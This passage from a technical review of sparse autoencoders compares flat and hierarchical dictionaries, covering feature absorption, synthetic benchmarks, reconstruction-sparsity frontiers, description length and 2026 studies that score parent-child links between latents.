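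Matryoshka SAEs kept their advantage when the trees were narrower and deeper, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. But the SAEs' smallest nested level had 128 latents, matching the number of trees in both versions, which may have made it easier to learn the roots first. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the SAEs a modified loss for reviving inactive latents, which improved their scores.

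Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) obtained a different ranking on the same benchmark in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They reused the training settings from their own synthetic tests and measured the average cosine between features and their closest matches. With 20 active latents, a flat TopK SAE scored 0.64, JumpReLU (a flat design with learned activation thresholds) 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but they found that the Matryoshka SAE recovered features better than JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The two studies used different scores and settings, so the Matryoshka advantage may depend on how researchers train and measure the SAEs.

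### Plascencia's phase diagram

The concept of absorption applies only if latents at least roughly follow the true features, and Plascencia found settings in which they do not. The experiment follows a protocol from the MAIS research agenda, where the question was when an SAE recovers a planted dictionary and when it merges parents with their children. The generator has 256 features, arranged in 128 pairs, in a 64-dimensional space. In a nested pair, the child can fire only with its parent, and the share of nested pairs ranges from none to all.

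Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 for each of ten combinations of nesting, L1 penalty and dictionary size. Recovery counted as full only if each feature had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. A latent counted as merged only if it was almost exactly a combination of two features, with a substantial share of each.

No SAE recovered the whole dictionary, and none contained a merged latent, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between features and latents (0.42%) succeeded. The SAEs still achieved nearly perfect reconstruction, but with far too many active latents. With no nesting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average input that contained eight true features. Training one setting for twice as long made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with ordinary minibatches across all 165 combinations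 in the protocol, also produced no full recovery and no merging.

These results look very different from those of the small trees, and the set-ups differ in several ways.

| Generator | Features | Dimensions | Average active features | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | 20 | 20 | 1.2 | 8 million |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical* | 20 | 20 | 1.4 | 3 million |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 200 million |
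| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 262,144, reused |

SynthSAEBench has more features per dimension than Plascencia's data, but its individual overlaps are smaller. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.125 in 64 dimensions and ±0.036 in 768. With eight active features in 64 dimensions, the overlaps add up to noise of roughly √8 × 0.125, or 0.35 of one feature's strength. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the noise is about 0.21.

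The training method may matter as much. Plascencia used a fixed L1 penalty, with no mechanism to limit the number of active latents or revive inactive ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested L1 SAEs, but they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen L0, which rules out codes as dense as Plascencia's. Some toy experiments also start from a more favorable position. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues started one test of Matryoshka SAEs at the correct dictionary to see whether training would move away from it. This tests whether the correct solution is stable, but not whether training can find it from a random start.

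The criteria are also strict, especially the one for merging. A latent matches a feature if it is within 18 degrees of it (a cosine of at least 0.95), but it counts as merged only if it lies within about 3 degrees of the plane that contains the two features. A latent that mixed a parent and a child but also picked up a little of a third feature would not count as merged, and neither would a mild case of absorption. If the features are orthogonal, a latent like the one for "short" in Gemma, which has a cosine of 0.12 with its parent, has a cosine of 0.99 with its own specific part, so it would count as a successful recovery of the child.

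Even so, neither a strict definition of merging nor nesting can explain why so few latents matched any feature. In the larger set of 3,300 SAEs, the best setting without nesting matched 4.6% of features, and the best setting with every pair nested matched 4.5%. Korznikov and colleagues also found poor recovery without a hierarchy. They generated 3,200 independent features, each equally likely to fire, in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

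Plascencia's result therefore does not contradict the theory of absorption, which describes dictionaries that are close to optimal. It shows that training can stop far from that point, where a search for parents and children has almost no correct latents to link. The result also does not isolate the effect of nesting, because nesting makes children rarer too. This generator does not compensate for the gate, so a nested child fires on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32.

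### Recovering features and recovering links

SynthSAEBench and Plascencia's experiment score each feature separately, so a parent and its child can both score well even if the link between them isn't visible. Suppose an SAE has learned the absorbed dictionary for animals and dogs. Its animal latent fires on 15% of inputs instead of 20%, which gives it 100% precision, 75% recall and an F1 score of 0.86, close to the best average in SynthSAEBench. The dog latent fires on exactly the right inputs and has an F1 score of 1. But the two latents never fire together, so activation coverage is zero and a co-activation search would miss the link.

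F1 does not reveal this because it does not depend on which inputs the errors occur on. If the animal latent instead missed a random quarter of all animals, its F1 score would be the same, but it would still cover 75% of the dog latent's activations.

SynthSAEBench could already be used to test links, because its 128 trees contain 10,752 known parent–child links, one for every feature in a tree except the roots. After matching latents to features, researchers could calculate what share of an SAE's reported links are real and, among pairs in which it recovered both features, what share of the real links it found. Scoring it against all 10,752 links would penalize a small dictionary for its size. Each feature has at most one parent, so a dictionary of 4,096 latents with one feature each can represent fewer than 4,096 links.

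### The control without a hierarchy

Tests on a planted tree show whether a method can find a hierarchy that exists. Answering the main question also requires a null model, in which researchers would train each hierarchical SAE on data whose features have no parents or children and count the links it produces.

The SynthSAEBench generator could produce suitable data if researchers removed steps 4 to 6 and the compensation for them. Each feature would then fire about as often as before, but no feature would imply another. Two versions would be useful, one where all features fire independently and one where step 2 still makes some features fire together. The second would test whether a method mistakes ordinary correlation for hierarchy.

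Simply counting links would not work for every design. Grandien and colleagues note that the expert SAE's graph is fixed, so it has the same number of links on any data. The feature-forest SAE gives parents to a fixed share of its latents, so with the sizes Luo and colleagues used, it would produce about 22,900 links whether or not the data had a hierarchy. For these designs, researchers would have to count only the links that pass a further test, such as the reconstruction condition Cao and colleagues proposed, or compare the links' average scores on data with and without a hierarchy.

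The control would also reveal false links that are hard to detect in a real network. Suppose "red" occurs on 5% of inputs, independently of "animal", and a Tree SAE places its latent for "red" under its latent for "animal". The gate then lets the red latent fire only on red animals, which make up 1% of inputs. Activation coverage is 100%, as it would be for "dog". With synthetic data, researchers would know that "red" also occurs on another 4% of inputs, where the latent doesn't fire, but in a real network they would see only a latent for red animals, which looks like a reasonable child of "animal".

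If features are independent and none fires on more than 40% of inputs, an accurate flat dictionary should produce almost no pairs with 90% coverage. Any substantial number of links recovered from it would come from errors in the dictionary. These false links would be a particular risk in dictionaries as dense as Plascencia's, in which the average latent was active on up to 48% of inputs.

No published experiment appears to run this control. Korznikov and colleagues came close when they trained Matryoshka SAEs on independent features, but they measured only feature recovery and did not look for links. Plascencia's settings without nesting also have no hierarchy, but Plascencia used flat SAEs and did not analyze links. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with deliberately damaged ones, including one with random weights and one with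 shuffled decoder directions. This tests whether a score can be used to identify a bad dictionary, but the planted trees remain in the data. The nearest test of links is a 24-feature experiment in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, which includes 32 false relations for each method to reject, though its data also contain real ones.

The missing control would take little compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training an SAE on 200 million synthetic samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

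## Reconstruction and sparsity as a comparison between flat and hierarchical dictionaries

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers usually compare SAE designs by how well each one reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. A hierarchical SAE could do well on this test because its tree fits the network, or because it has more parameters, uses more computation or has a better encoder.

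### The frontier

Researchers train each design at several values of L0 and plot its reconstruction error against L0. This curve is the design's frontier, and a lower curve is better. Researchers commonly measure error by variance explained, which compares the squared error with the total variance of the activations, or by downstream loss. To measure downstream loss, they replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Downstream loss is more relevant to the main question because errors in directions that later layers ignore don't affect it.

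A fair comparison should also hold width, parameters, computation and training data fixed, since increasing any of them can lower the error at the same L0. No comparison on a language model holds all of these fixed.

| Design | Network | What differs from the flat baseline, besides the design | Variance explained | Downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE (nested sizes) | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | about 50% more training time | 70% against 72% at an L0 of 40 | similar at higher L0 |
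| Expert SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | more parameters, more active latents | better | better |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | extra loss terms | better | better |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | far more computation | best of all designs tested | best of all designs tested |

The Matryoshka comparison is the best controlled, because Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs and the flat ones on the same data, in the same order, with the same hyperparameters. They expected slightly worse reconstruction because the nested loss prevents the SAE from saving latents through splitting and absorption. Since the downstream loss was similar at higher L0, they suggest that the Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses.

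The expert SAE is harder to compare with a flat SAE. Muchane and colleagues kept 32 top-level latents active in both, but each active parent in the expert SAE also selects a child, so up to 64 latents contribute to a reconstruction. Each parent also has its own pair of projection matrices. With 16 children per parent, this gives the expert SAE about five times as many parameters as a flat SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and with 64 children about nine times. The computation hardly changes because only the active experts run. Muchane and colleagues report that an expert SAE with 64 children per parent matched a flat SAE that needed four times the computation.

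With width, data and L0 held fixed, Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE reconstructed substantially better than flat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. This is surprising because the gate only restricts which latents can be active together, so a flat SAE with the same decoder could in principle use every combination of latents that the Tree SAE uses. The improvement must therefore come from training or from the encoder, where the gate lets a child's activation depend on its parent's in a way that a linear map followed by TopK cannot.

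Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction in that comparison, and again in *training matching pursuit saes on llms*, a forum post about SAEs with 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The post compares designs at L0 values of about 85 and 265, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the worst reconstruction at both. Training the matching pursuit SAE took about 24 hours, compared with about 2 for a flat SAE, because each step of matching pursuit needs as much computation as a standard SAE's whole encoder.

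### When the correct dictionary loses

At equal L0, a dictionary can have lower error than another, and so look better on a frontier plot, even though it represents the true features less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using synthetic activations made from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together in every latent, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0.

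They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. For a real model, they suggest finding the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse probing results were also best at this L0. They conclude that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

Hierarchy adds to the problem because a faithful dictionary needs more active latents than an absorbed one. Suppose we limit both animal–dog dictionaries to an average of 0.20 active latents. The absorbed dictionary still reconstructs every input exactly. The faithful one needs 0.25 to do the same, so it must leave the dog latent off for every dog, which gives an error of 0.05. At equal L0, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs better even though it hides the hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE's two-point deficit is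 therefore weak evidence against it.

### Equal L0 is not equal complexity

L0 counts active latents but ignores how freely the SAE can choose them. Suppose a flat dictionary has 16,384 latents and uses any 32 of them on each input. The number of bits needed to specify the choice is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets:

log₂ C(16,384, 32) ≈ 330 bits.

Now arrange the same number of latents as 1,024 parents with 15 children each. On each input, the SAE chooses 16 parents and one child of each, so 32 latents are again active. The cost is

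log₂ C(1,024, 16) + 16 log₂ 15 ≈ 116 + 63 ≈ 178 bits.

The two dictionaries have the same width and L0, but the flat one has about 2¹⁵² times as many possible sets of active latents.

Encoding the strengths of the active latents also takes bits. At 7 bits per strength, the totals are 554 bits for the flat dictionary and 402 for the tree. With 402 bits, the flat dictionary could encode only 22 or 23 active latents, so it would be fairer to compare it with this tree at that L0.

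By the same calculation, a published expert SAE with 16,384 parents and 16 children per parent needs 330 bits to choose 32 parents and 128 to choose their children. Encoding the 64 strengths brings the total to about 906 bits, compared with 554 for its flat baseline. The real difference is smaller because many children are barely active, but the expert SAE's better reconstruction did not come from a more restricted code.

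The Tree SAE used a more restricted code. In the sparsest two-layer version, 26 of 6,144 first-layer latents and 6 of 18,432 second-layer latents are active. If every first-layer latent had three children, the 6 second-layer latents would be chosen from the 78 children of the active parents, and specifying which latents are active in both layers would take about 267 bits. Choosing any 32 of the 24,576 latents would take 349 bits. About 35 of the 82 bits saved come from fixing how many latents are active in each layer, not from the links between parents and children. The real saving is probably smaller, because frequently active parents tend to have more children.

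### Comparing dictionaries by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn this kind of counting into a general method. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, within some tolerance for error, as SAE activations plus a decoder that turns them back into vectors. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Among SAEs with the same error, they prefer the one with the shortest description. The decoder has to be sent only once, so with enough data the activations dominate the cost. For a flat dictionary with D latents and B bits per strength, a rough upper bound on the cost per input is

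L0 × (B + log₂ D).

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the bound is 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision. But the sparsest code is not the shortest. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1 but needs about 2,000 bits to identify the right latent. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 because they multiply the two terms in the formula instead of adding them.)

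They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using flat SAEs with equal error. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Denser dictionaries had latents for small fragments, and sparser ones had latents that resembled whole digits. This supports the method on one simple dataset, although the researchers themselves judged that strokes were the right parts.

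They also argue that a tree shortens the description. In their example, if the animal latent is inactive, there is no need to send anything about birds. The table applies this to the animal–dog example, leaving out the strengths.

| Dictionary | How the code works | Average bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | each latent sent separately | 1.008 |
| Absorbed | each latent sent separately | 0.896 |
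| Faithful | "dog" sent only if "animal" is active | 0.884 |
| Absorbed | "other animal" sent only if "dog" is inactive | 0.884 |

The tree beats both codes that send the latents separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues say it always will. But the last row shows that the absorbed dictionary does equally well if its code uses the fact that its two latents never fire together. The saving comes from using information about how the latents depend on each other, which both dictionaries contain.

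Counting the bits for activation strengths can even reverse the result. If "animal" and "dog" always grow stronger or weaker together, encoding a dog takes one number with the absorbed dictionary and two with the faithful one. At 7 bits per strength, the absorbed dictionary totals about 2.3 bits per input and the faithful one about 2.6. Description length is a fairer measure of complexity than L0, but it isn't always lower for the dictionary with the visible hierarchy.

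### Is a match with fewer codes evidence of a hierarchy?

Even so, low reconstruction error can be reasonable evidence of hierarchical structure. Suppose a tree matches a flat dictionary's error while allowing only a tiny fraction of its feature combinations. If the activations lacked that structure, the tree would rule out many of the combinations needed to reconstruct them, and its error should be higher. A match therefore suggests that the combinations the network produces mostly fit the tree. Muchane and colleagues use a related argument when they say that their SAE's extra capacity is highly constrained.

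Having to store the links only slightly weakens this argument. In the example with 1,024 parents, recording the parent of each of the 15,360 children takes 10 bits per child, or 153,600 bits in total. The tree saves 152 bits on every input, so it saves as many bits as the links take up after about 1,000 inputs.

A more serious difficulty is that the two SAEs differ in more than their codes. A hierarchical SAE usually has extra loss terms, which can help or hinder training whether or not the tree is correct. The Tree SAE beat a flat SAE that could in principle have matched it, which shows how much these training effects can matter. If the flat SAE is far from its optimum, a hierarchical SAE can match it even when the tree rules out useful combinations of features.

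A more flexible encoder can also reduce error without finding better features. Matching pursuit did this in the synthetic tests by exploiting accidental overlaps, and the language model results fit the same explanation. In the forum post, the matching-pursuit SAEs did worse than the others on sparse probing and much worse on absorption. Cao and colleagues also found more absorption and splitting in their matching-pursuit SAE than in a flat TopK SAE. Matching pursuit doesn't restrict the possible combinations either, so its low error can't support the argument from fewer codes.

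Finally, a tree can reconstruct well with the wrong links. Take the corpus in which dogs appear only in veterinary records, and suppose that records and animals are equally common. If we move the dog latent from "animal" to "veterinary record", the gate still lets it fire on every dog, so the reconstruction and the number of bits stay the same. Researchers therefore have to test the links separately. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a good hierarchy, and none of them concerns reconstruction error.

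Testing on data without a hierarchy, the control missing from the synthetic tests, would also strengthen this argument. If a tree matched a flat dictionary on real activations but did much worse than it on data without a hierarchy, the match would be evidence of structure in the activations. None of the comparisons above reports this control. Such a result would still support the tree's general form more than any particular link, and the structure could still come from the text.

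### How reliable the other benchmarks are

Because reconstruction alone is not enough to compare SAEs, researchers also rank them by other scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests six of these scores by recomputing each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking it through training, and comparing it with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation were the worst of the tests. With 500 latents zeroed, scores on both fell during training, as if training made the SAE worse. With 50 zeroed, one SAE averaged 0.094 on targeted perturbation, but two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On the synthetic data, a dictionary made from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting. Bussmann and colleagues'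 Matryoshka SAE beat all six flat designs on these two tests, but those wins are now weak evidence that it is better.

Sparse probing did better in the audit. Its scores rose with the true quality of the synthetic SAEs, and a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable metric tested. The forum post on matching pursuit used a similarly large set of probing tasks, so its poor result for that design is more credible.

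Small changes to one design are much harder to rank. The audit compared four Matryoshka SAEs with different numbers of levels, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, a different SAE scored best with each seed. Earlier findings about the best number of levels or the best weight for each level therefore need to be checked with repeated training runs, at least where they rest on these scores. The audit did not cover the absorption score, so it is not evidence for or against the tenfold difference in absorption between Matryoshka and flat SAEs.

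## Direct comparisons of built-in and recovered links on real activations

Three studies from 2026 test the links between latents, which reconstruction error and the standard benchmarks do not measure. Each study applies one set of criteria to the links of several SAE designs. The studies rank the designs differently, and some of their criteria closely match what one of the designs optimizes.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

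Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy in which children are special cases of their parents. They score each requirement without human labels.

| Requirement | In the animal–dog example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | each latent stands for one recognizable concept | average similarity of the images that activate the latent |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "dog" is more specific than "animal" | share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
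| Sibling similarity | "dog" and "cat" have something in common | similarity between the siblings' average images |
| Activation implication | "animal" is active whenever "dog" is | activation coverage |
| Activation dominance | "animal" is at least as strong as "dog" | share of inputs activating both on which the parent is at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | most animals also activate a latent for their kind | share of the parent's activations on which some child is active |
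| Conditional correlation | "animal" gets stronger when "dog" does | rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's, where some child is active |

The first three scores compare image embeddings, giving more weight to images that activate the latent strongly. To check the abstractness score, Grandien and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, an image collection with a hand-made hierarchy of classes, and the child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of the links. But ImageNet classes are coherent, while many latents fire on unrelated images. These latents get low similarity scores, as very general concepts do, so they look like good parents and bad children.

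Activation implication can't help us choose between built-in and recovered links, because the 90% threshold guarantees it for recovered links and the architecture guarantees it for the expert SAE (H-SAE). The H-SAE's architecture also makes frequent refinement nearly automatic.

### Six designs on three networks

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE: a flat TopK SAE, the two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, a matching-pursuit SAE, the expert SAE, and EWG-SAE, which divides its dictionary into groups with different sparsity penalties. They gave each SAE about 6,144 latents and trained each kind with three random seeds. They used embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and image-patch activations from Gemma 4 E2B, which processes both images and text.

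The flat SAE produced sensible groups without hierarchical training. On CLIP, its graph included about a third of its latents. Children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to each other. On DINOv2 and Gemma 4, the graph included only about 14% of the latents. Parents often fired without any of their children, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. EWG-SAE did no better than the flat SAE.

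The nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE had the deepest graph on CLIP, but specificity increased clearly only from the first level to the second. Below that, the graph mostly linked latents that often fired together and were about equally specific. The researchers kept only the 64 strongest latents from every SAE, so the extra depth did not come from having more active latents during the test. Near-duplicate latents could still explain some of the extra depth.

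The expert SAE scored close to zero on abstractness, far below the 0.5 expected from random links. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to children that represent no recognizable concept. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

This result conflicts with the sensible examples that Muchane and colleagues found in language models, and the configuration may be part of the reason. The expert SAE in this comparison had 361 parents, with 32 active per image, so the average parent fired on 9% of images. With the 16,384 parents that Muchane and colleagues used on Gemma 2, the average parent would fire on only 0.2% of tokens. The expert SAE also left 26% of the variance unexplained on DINOv2, compared with 20% for the flat SAE, although on Gemma 2 an expert SAE had reconstructed better than a flat one. The test is therefore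 good evidence against this expert SAE but weaker evidence against the architecture.

The differences between the designs were similar on all three networks. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE training limits the quality of the hierarchies more than the network does. The network did affect the size of the graph, however. The flat SAE had about 3,000 links on CLIP and 1,100 on DINOv2.

### Parents that weaken as their children strengthen

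Under soft absorption both latents still fire, so coverage doesn't fall, but the relationship between their strengths can change. Suppose an input is su + tw, where s is the strength of "animal" and t the strength of the part specific to dogs. If the dog latent's direction has tilted to w + δu, exact reconstruction requires the dog latent to fire at t and the animal latent at s − δt. The animal latent therefore weakens as t grows, and if s and t vary independently, the two latents' strengths are negatively correlated.

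Grandien and colleagues found that the correlation between a parent's strength and its children's was positive on average in every SAE, but each SAE also had many parents whose strength fell as their children's rose. They suggest that the sparsity penalty may need rethinking, since a denser SAE with consistent strengths could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

A negative correlation is fairly good evidence of soft absorption, but a correlation near zero is not. In the default setting of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic generator, a child's strength does not depend on its parent's, so even a perfect dictionary would show no correlation. They say this independence may be unrealistic for many natural concepts. The correlation can also be high despite soft absorption. If s and t are always equal, the animal latent fires at (1 − δ)s and the dog latent at s, so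 the correlation is perfect whatever δ is.

Activation dominance has a similar weakness because it depends on how strong the features are. The "short" latent in Gemma would be stronger than its parent even in a faithful dictionary, because its own part is much longer than the part it shares. Grandien and colleagues give a visual example: a model may assign higher confidence to an image showing an egg than to the egg being a chicken's. They therefore expect dominance only on average. A high score also doesn't guarantee a meaningful graph. Masked cosine similarity produced a graph for the matching-pursuit SAE that averaged 94% on dominance but had near-zero abstractness.

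### One procedure for every dictionary

Grandien and colleagues built every graph except the expert SAE's with the same coverage procedure, which Wittenmayer and colleagues had developed for a Matryoshka SAE. The shared procedure makes the graphs comparable, but it does not suit every dictionary equally well.

Matching pursuit, which gave an empty graph on CLIP, is the clearest case. Suppose its dictionary has an animal latent along u and an absorbed dog latent along (u + w)/√2, and the input is u + 0.9w. The dog latent has the larger inner product with the input, so the encoder picks it first. Subtracting its contribution leaves 0.05u − 0.05w, so the encoder is unlikely to pick the animal latent as one of its 64. If this happens on more than one in ten dog inputs, the link misses the 90% threshold. The empty graph therefore doesn't show that CLIP, or even this dictionary, lacks a hierarchy.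 On Gemma 4, two of the three seeds produced a graph, and each graph had a single parent.

The procedure also filters recovered links more strictly than built-in ones. When Grandien and colleagues stopped removing small groups and parents with very many children, the flat SAE's graph grew but its scores for interpretability and frequent refinement fell. They scored all 5,776 of the expert SAE's links. Applying the same filters to both would be fairer, but it would probably not close the gap. Hardly any of the expert SAE's children were more specific than their parents, so even the best third of its links would include few good ones.

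The filtering has a drawback for flat SAEs too, because absorption can hide real links from a coverage search. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure uses only one of their seven requirements and may not produce the best graph for every SAE.

### Inferring whole sets of parents

Grandien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by fixing the top of the hierarchy and discovering the lower parts after training. Shen and colleagues combine them differently in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. Their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE) recovers links from flat dictionaries, trains on those links and then recovers them again:

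1. Train four flat SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents each.
2. For each latent, consider sets of up to three parents from any of the four dictionaries.
3. Accept a set only if all its parents are active together on at least 40% of the child's activations, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide. The set must also beat its own subsets and the other sets of the same size.
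4. Continue training with a loss that favors the accepted links. During this step, assign any part of a child's direction that overlaps with its parents to the parents, and add latents where errors persist.
5. Infer every parent set again from the updated dictionaries, and repeat until little changes.

Comparing whole sets of parents helps exclude redundant ones. If "dog" and "animal" both seem to be parents of "poodle", the method keeps both only if the pair explains the poodle latent better than either alone.

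The resemblance score in step 3 is

S = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ zₚdₚ‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²,

where E is the average over inputs that activate the child, and each latent's contribution is its activation z times its decoder direction d. The method sets the threshold above 99% of the scores for random and deliberately wrong parents, and never below 0.01. These controls serve as a null model for the score.

The score misses real links in a faithful dictionary. On a dog input, the child contributes w and the parent contributes u, so S = 1 − 2/1 = −1, and the method rejects the true parent. Suppose instead that a small dictionary has the animal latent and a larger one has a dog latent along (u + w)/√2. The child then contributes u + w, the difference is w, and S = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The method therefore finds a parent only when the child's direction contains part of the parent's. That overlap is much more likely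 when the two latents belong to separate dictionaries, each of which reconstructs the whole activation. On Gemma 2 2B, only 0.33% of the final links connected latents in the same dictionary. Most AG-SAE links therefore resemble feature splitting between dictionaries of different sizes more than a parent and child that jointly represent an input.

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on synthetic activations with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. Each method also had to reject 32 false relations: 4 pairs that were only correlated, 12 links to more distant ancestors and 16 incomplete sets of parents. AG-SAE recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected all 32 false relations. The feature-forest SAE (HSAE) and the Tree SAE each found the correct parent for two of the eight features with one parent, and neither can represent a feature with two parents.

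This test favored AG-SAE in two ways. The generator gave related features correlated directions, which the resemblance score depends on, and the comparison included no links recovered from a flat SAE. A flat SAE found all 24 features, but Shen and colleagues credited it with only the eight that have no parents, because it stores no links. AG-SAE was trained as a flat SAE for 38,000 of its 40,000 steps, so its success may come more from how it infers links than from how it trains on them.

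### Three checks on Gemma's links

For real activations, Shen and colleagues used layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and text the methods had not seen. Each sampled link had to pass three checks:

- **Prediction:** the parents predict the child's contribution better than no parents, any subset of them, or other sets of the same size.
- **Non-redundancy:** the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide.
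- **Meaning:** a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judges from descriptions of the latents whether the child is a special case of its parents. It also sees example texts when there is one parent, but not which method produced the link.

The table's first three columns cover links with a single parent, and the last column also includes sets of two or three parents for the methods that allow them.

| Method | Prediction | Non-redundancy | Meaning | All three |
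|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Flat SAEs, recovered links | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Feature-forest SAE | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, recovered links | 60.4% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

The first two checks closely follow AG-SAE's rules for accepting links, and its training loss favors the same properties. On new text, these checks are a useful test of whether the links are stable, but not an independent test of whether they are correct. The feature forest also benefits, because its training rewards agreement between the contributions of parents and children.

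The third check is more independent, since no method was trained on the language model's judgments. The language model approved 69.1% of the links recovered from flat SAEs, against 56.9% and 23.3% for the two built-in designs. AG-SAE did better still, leading the flat SAEs by 7.8 points. Each sample contained 800 links, so sampling error is unlikely to explain that lead, but the results don't measure how much it varies between training runs. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the language model approves random pairs, so the percentages are more useful for ranking methods than for estimating how many links are real.

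The last column is harder to compare because it covers different kinds of links. For AG-SAE and the flat SAEs, half the sample consists of sets with two or three parents, which are harder to get right, while the feature forest and the Tree SAE have only single parents. The paper reports AG-SAE's results for larger sets separately, so we can work out its rate on single-parent links, which is 74.0%. For the flat SAEs, the published figures only imply a single-parent rate between 48.6% and 69.1%. The feature forest's rate of 51.1% is near the bottom of that range, so its apparent lead over recovered links may come entirely from the difference in samples.

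A pass rate also doesn't reflect how many links a method reports. AG-SAE assigned parents to 7,091 of its 30,720 latents, while the feature forest, with the same dictionary sizes, assigned parents to about 22,900. If the sampled rates hold throughout, AG-SAE has about 5,100 parent sets that pass all three checks and the feature forest has about 11,700. Someone who needs a few reliable links would prefer AG-SAE, but it probably misses many that the feature forest finds.

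Shen and colleagues also trained AG-SAE on Gemma's activations for biomedical text and on activations from another model, Qwen3.5 2B, and found similar rates. Between 61% and 72% of links passed all three checks. They did not test whether individual links reappeared when the text changed, so we can't tell from this result whether the links reflect structure in the network or in the text.

### Why Tree SAE leads in one test and comes last in another

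In the evaluation by Cao and colleagues, Tree SAEs had the most hierarchical pairs, and they still had more than Matryoshka SAEs when the dictionaries were a quarter or twice the original size. That test compares the parent's and child's decoder directions with a probe for the child, while the prediction check compares the parent with the child latent's own contribution.

In the faithful animal–dog dictionary, a probe for dogs can point partly along u and partly along w, so it can be close to both latents, and the pair passes the test by Cao and colleagues. But the child contributes only w, which a parent along u can't predict, so the pair fails the prediction check. Real Tree SAEs are close to this case. Their average parent–child cosine on GPT-2 is about 0.04, so a parent could explain at most 0.04², or about 0.002, of the child's contribution, and the check requires it to beat the alternatives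 by 0.001.

The Tree SAE won the test by Cao and colleagues, but the test also resembles its training, since the Tree SAE's gate and loss both favor pairs that pass. For every design, Cao and colleagues used the version of the co-activation search that had worked best on Tree SAEs.

Dead latents may explain more of the Tree SAE's poor result on Gemma. Its links pass each of the three checks at nearly the same rate, and 18.8% pass all three, compared with about 1.4% if the checks were independent. The same links must therefore tend to fail every check, as they would if their child latents never fired. The test by Cao and colleagues would not reveal this problem, because nobody can train a probe for a latent that never fires. Repeating the Gemma comparison with only active children would show how much of the gap remains.

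### Better recovery or better training

One experiment by Shen and colleagues separates the effect of inferring links from the effect of training on them. They kept a flat dictionary fixed and changed only the way they chose sets of several parents. The share of sets that passed the prediction and non-redundancy checks rose from 31.7% when they chose each parent separately to 64.3% when they compared whole sets. Training the dictionary on the resulting graph and inferring the links again added only another 5.4 points.

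About 86% of the improvement therefore came from better recovery, without changing the dictionary. This result excludes the language model's judgments, and the winning procedure selects sets by nearly the same criteria as the two checks. Still, it suggests that poor results for recovered links can reflect a poor search. For the flat SAEs, the main comparison used masked cosine similarity with scaled activation strengths, which had performed worst of the four versions Cao and colleagues compared on Tree SAEs.

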